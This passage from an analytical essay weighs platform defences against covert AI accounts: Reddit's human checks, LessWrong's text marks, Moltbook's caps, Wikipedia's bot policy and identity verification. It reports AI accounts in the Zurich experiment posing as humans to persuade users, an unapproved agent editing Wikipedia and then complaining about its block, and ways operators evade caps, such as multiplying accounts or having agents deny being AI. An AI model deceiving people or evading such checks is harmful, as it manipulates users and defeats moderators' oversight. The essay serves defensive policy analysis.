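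A detection rate of 62% (21 of 34 accounts) is respectable, but an operator can compensate by opening more accounts. At that rate, an operator would have to open about 89 accounts for 34 to survive. It is also unclear how early the filters acted, and a comment may persuade the poster before the filters catch the account.

The forum's users did worse, since according to the draft none of them raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet. In their announcement, the moderators assured users that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts, which suggests that users could not normally accuse each other of being bots in public.

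A posting limit would not have helped, because many human users post far more often than the 34 accounts did. The accounts averaged about 45 comments each over four months, or one every two or three days.

### The ethical response

The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They filed a complaint with the university and objected that the team had switched from "values based" to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics committee. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee had already advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. The article also quotes the prompt used to profile posters, in which the researchers falsely told the model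 that the posters had given informed consent.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. That is a strong objection to the part of the study that measured persuasiveness. An archive can't show whether a live community would notice covert agents, but the researchers could have asked the moderators whether the forum would accept a trial in which everyone knew that some accounts might be AI. Users would probably have been more suspicious, so the trial would have underestimated how well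 covert agents can hide.

### Reddit's bot labels and human checks

Soon after the experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would work with outside services to verify that users are human. Reddit announced the detailed rules on 25 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), they include an [App] label for permitted automated accounts, selective human verification and continued removal of spam bots.

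Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that developers can register their bots to receive the label, which has appeared on account profiles since 31 March. According to TechSpot, other accounts have to prove that a human is behind them only if Reddit detects signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting. Huffman expects this to be rare. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first checks use methods built into the user's device, such as Face ID or a passkey (a cryptographic key that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN), and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

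These rules would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment. The accounts posted slowly and after a delay, so they might never have triggered a check. If they had, a researcher could have passed it by unlocking a phone. Huffman describes the aim as confirming "there is a person behind the account", and these semi-automated accounts did have a researcher reviewing their comments.

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticises Reddit for checking only accounts it already suspects. According to the article, a company that wants to plant a recommendation can buy an old account and about 40 cents' worth of upvotes. An established account is less likely to look suspicious, and any check it passed before the sale would not have verified the new owner.

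Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*. That is a lot of enforcement, but nobody knows how many bots the company misses. A better test would be for an outside team to run harmless bots with Reddit's permission and count how many the company catches.

### Marking passages instead of accounts

A mark on an account can't show that a human user has pasted in text from a chatbot. LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, has announced a policy of marking the text instead. Authors must put AI-written passages in a separate block that names the model. The rule also covers text that a person wrote and an AI substantially revised, or the reverse. It exempts light editing, code, and facts or arguments that the author found with an AI's help but put into their own words.

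Authors must mark their own text, but the site also runs a detector and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. One author worried that the rule would put an off-putting mark on several popular posts written with substantial AI help. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and the detector would not have flagged them. In practice, the boundary depends partly on a detector and a moderator's judgement.

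The mark's design also caused confusion. The block used a different typeface, and one reader at first thought only the paragraph naming the model was AI-written.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also requires authors to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but lets readers decide what to read. Both sites can rely on moderators who know many of the regular authors. A platform the size of Reddit would have to rely much more on the detector.

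### Moltbook's posting limits

Unlike most platforms, Moltbook is supposed to have AI agents as members and humans as observers. Clark's *Into the mist* describes it as a Reddit-like site that grew out of OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to its user's computer. At the start of February 2026, Clark put the number of participating agents in the tens of thousands.

The site's instructions for agents in early 2026 set strict-looking limits: one post every 30 minutes, and one comment every 20 seconds up to 50 a day. These limits applied to each account. An operator with *k* accounts and a cap of *r* posts an hour can therefore make:

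*k* × *r* posts an hour

The security company Wiz examined Moltbook's database in February 2026, after finding it exposed on the internet. It found about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found no limit on how fast someone could register new agents. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said that a single agent had registered 500,000 accounts.

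| Accounts under one operator | Posts allowed per hour | Comments allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 34 (as in the Reddit experiment) | 68 | 1,700 |
| 88 (Moltbook average) | 176 | 4,400 |
| 500,000 (Nagli's test) | 1,000,000 | 25,000,000 |

Under Moltbook's limits, the Zurich team could have posted its four months of comments in one day. The last row is a theoretical maximum, since the site's servers or other defences might have stopped posting at that rate. The average of 88 is misleading because a few people with huge numbers of accounts raise it. Most owners may have had only one or two agents.

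A lower cap would not have fixed this. To make *N* posts an hour, an operator needs *N* ÷ *r* accounts, so if each extra account costs *c*, the total cost is:

*c* × *N* ÷ *r*

If a platform halves its cap on posts per account, an operator needs twice as many accounts to post the same amount, which adds no cost when accounts are free. A cap restrains a determined operator only if creating new accounts costs money, takes effort or risks the loss of existing ones. The limit on follow-up messages from Meta's chatbots may have the same weakness.

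The exposed database undermined the marks as well as the caps. It contained the secret keys that programs use to post from an account, so anyone who found them could have taken over other people's agents. Wiz also reported that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a simple script. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing about the problem, but readers could not have been sure who wrote anything posted before then.

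### Caps that cover everything an operator runs

The obvious fix is to limit each owner to *R* posts an hour across all of their accounts. Opening more accounts then doesn't raise the limit, but someone who poses as *m* separate owners can still make *m* × *R* posts an hour.

*Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures* (Di Maio, 2026), a discussion draft for community groups at the web standards body W3C, proposes a shared cap on agents' actions. The "gateway", the software that connects agents to outside services, would count the actions of all the agents it serves and enforce the cap, which an agent's own settings could not override. This would work well when an owner has lost control of their agents. But an owner who meant to flood a site could run several gateways or, since much of this software is open source, remove the cap.

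Di Maio also proposes that a gateway should pause when many actions within a short time have the same target, such as one person's account. This would help against harassment, including unplanned pile-ons in which many people's agents react to the same trending post. It would do little against persuasion spread across many threads of a forum. The Zurich accounts, for example, posted their 1,532 archived comments in 1,515 threads.

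### Wikipedia's bot policy

Wikipedia has managed automated accounts for two decades, and its English edition combines several controls in one policy. A bot's operator must create a separate account for it, state on the account's page who runs it, and describe the proposed task in a public request. A group of experienced volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, examines the request and usually orders a short trial. If the trial goes well, the bot gets a flag that marks its edits.

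Under the policy, approved bots should edit no more than about once every ten seconds for ordinary tasks and once every five seconds for urgent ones. Operators must respond to complaints, many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

Wikipedia's cap of one edit every ten seconds allows a bot 360 edits an hour, 180 times Moltbook's limit on posts. Wikipedia can allow the higher rate because each bot has an approved task and an operator who is responsible for it. Operators can't get around the cap by opening more accounts without breaking the rules, since each account would need approval too.

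Operators also have a reason to want Wikipedia's bot flag. Editors can hide flagged edits from the lists they use to watch for vandalism, so a flagged bot can make thousands of small corrections without annoying everyone. Because flagged edits get less scrutiny, Wikipedia has to examine a bot before granting it the flag. Reddit's [App] label offers less to an operator whose bot is meant to pass as human.

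The policy developed around bots with narrow, repetitive tasks, such as fixing broken links. A short trial reveals a lot about such a bot but less about an agent built on a language model, which may write on any subject and argue with editors who object.

### AI agents that did not ask for approval

In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been writing and editing articles without approval. When an editor asked, it acknowledged being an AI. It later published blog posts complaining about the block.

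Running an unapproved bot was already a violation, so the editors didn't have to prove that the articles were bad or that the agent was manipulating anyone. On a forum with no approval rule, moderators would have had to argue about the content of each contribution.

But this agent had a name that hinted at what it was, and it answered honestly. An operator could instruct an agent to deny being an AI, write in a less recognisable style and edit at a human pace. Wikipedia would then depend on the same clues as Reddit. It has some advantages in finding them because every edit stays in a public history, and a few trusted editors can compare the internet addresses behind accounts they suspect belong to one person. Comparing addresses can link a careless operator's accounts, but an operator can route each account through a different address.

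A prior-approval rule therefore works best for operators who are willing to follow rules or who make mistakes. It is still useful, because many people who run an agent on a website probably mean no harm and don't know the site has a bot policy.

### Identity checks and what they cost

Platforms could try to find the remaining operators by checking identities, but the available checks establish different things.

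| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey or Face ID | Someone unlocked a device | How many accounts that person has, and who writes the posts |
| Registered bot operator | Which account answers for the bot | Bots that nobody registers |
| Proof of personhood | The account holder is one distinct person | Whether that person has handed the account to an agent |
| Government ID | The holder's legal identity | Whether that person has handed the account to an agent |

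Only the last two could support a firm cap per person. Proof of personhood is meant to do so without revealing a name. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has not already enrolled, then gives them a secret credential. When they join a website, software uses the credential to produce a code that stays the same on that site but differs on every other. The site can then count the posts under each code, and two sites can't match their records.

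Such a system would make it harder to increase *m*, the number of identities one operator can use. It would not limit *m* to one, because people could sell or lend their credentials. It also has to stop people from enrolling twice, which may mean scanning faces or eyes or checking official documents, so users must trust the issuer with data they would not give to the forum. Anyone who can't or won't enrol loses access.

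Government ID checks reduce users' anonymity the most. Reddit says ID is not its preferred method, but that age-verification laws may require it in some countries, including Britain and Australia, and in some US states (Slashdot, *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026). When Reddit announced wider age checks in December 2026, many users said they were considering deleting their accounts if they had to provide ID (Sanders, *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*, 2026). Their comments don't show how many would leave, and those checks are meant to find minors rather than bots. But users would have to provide the same documents for an ID check meant to find bots.

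The people with the most to lose from an ID requirement are often those whom the Zurich accounts imitated. A real survivor of sexual abuse may be willing to describe it on Reddit only because nobody can connect the account to a name. If the requirement drove such people away, the forum would lose true testimonies as well as false ones.

Platforms can reduce this burden by asking for stronger proof only where an account could do more harm. Reading and occasional commenting might require no check, while posting at high volume or running several accounts might require proof of personhood or a registered operator. The operator need not give a legal name. Di Maio suggests that an agent's owner should be traceable but may remain pseudonymous. Wikipedia already works roughly this way. A bot's operator there can be an editor known only by a username, who has a public record and can lose the right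 to run bots.

This arrangement would limit mass posting, but the Zurich accounts would have stayed below almost any high-volume threshold. To catch them, a platform would have to check even occasional commenters, and a team with 34 willing people could still have passed the checks.
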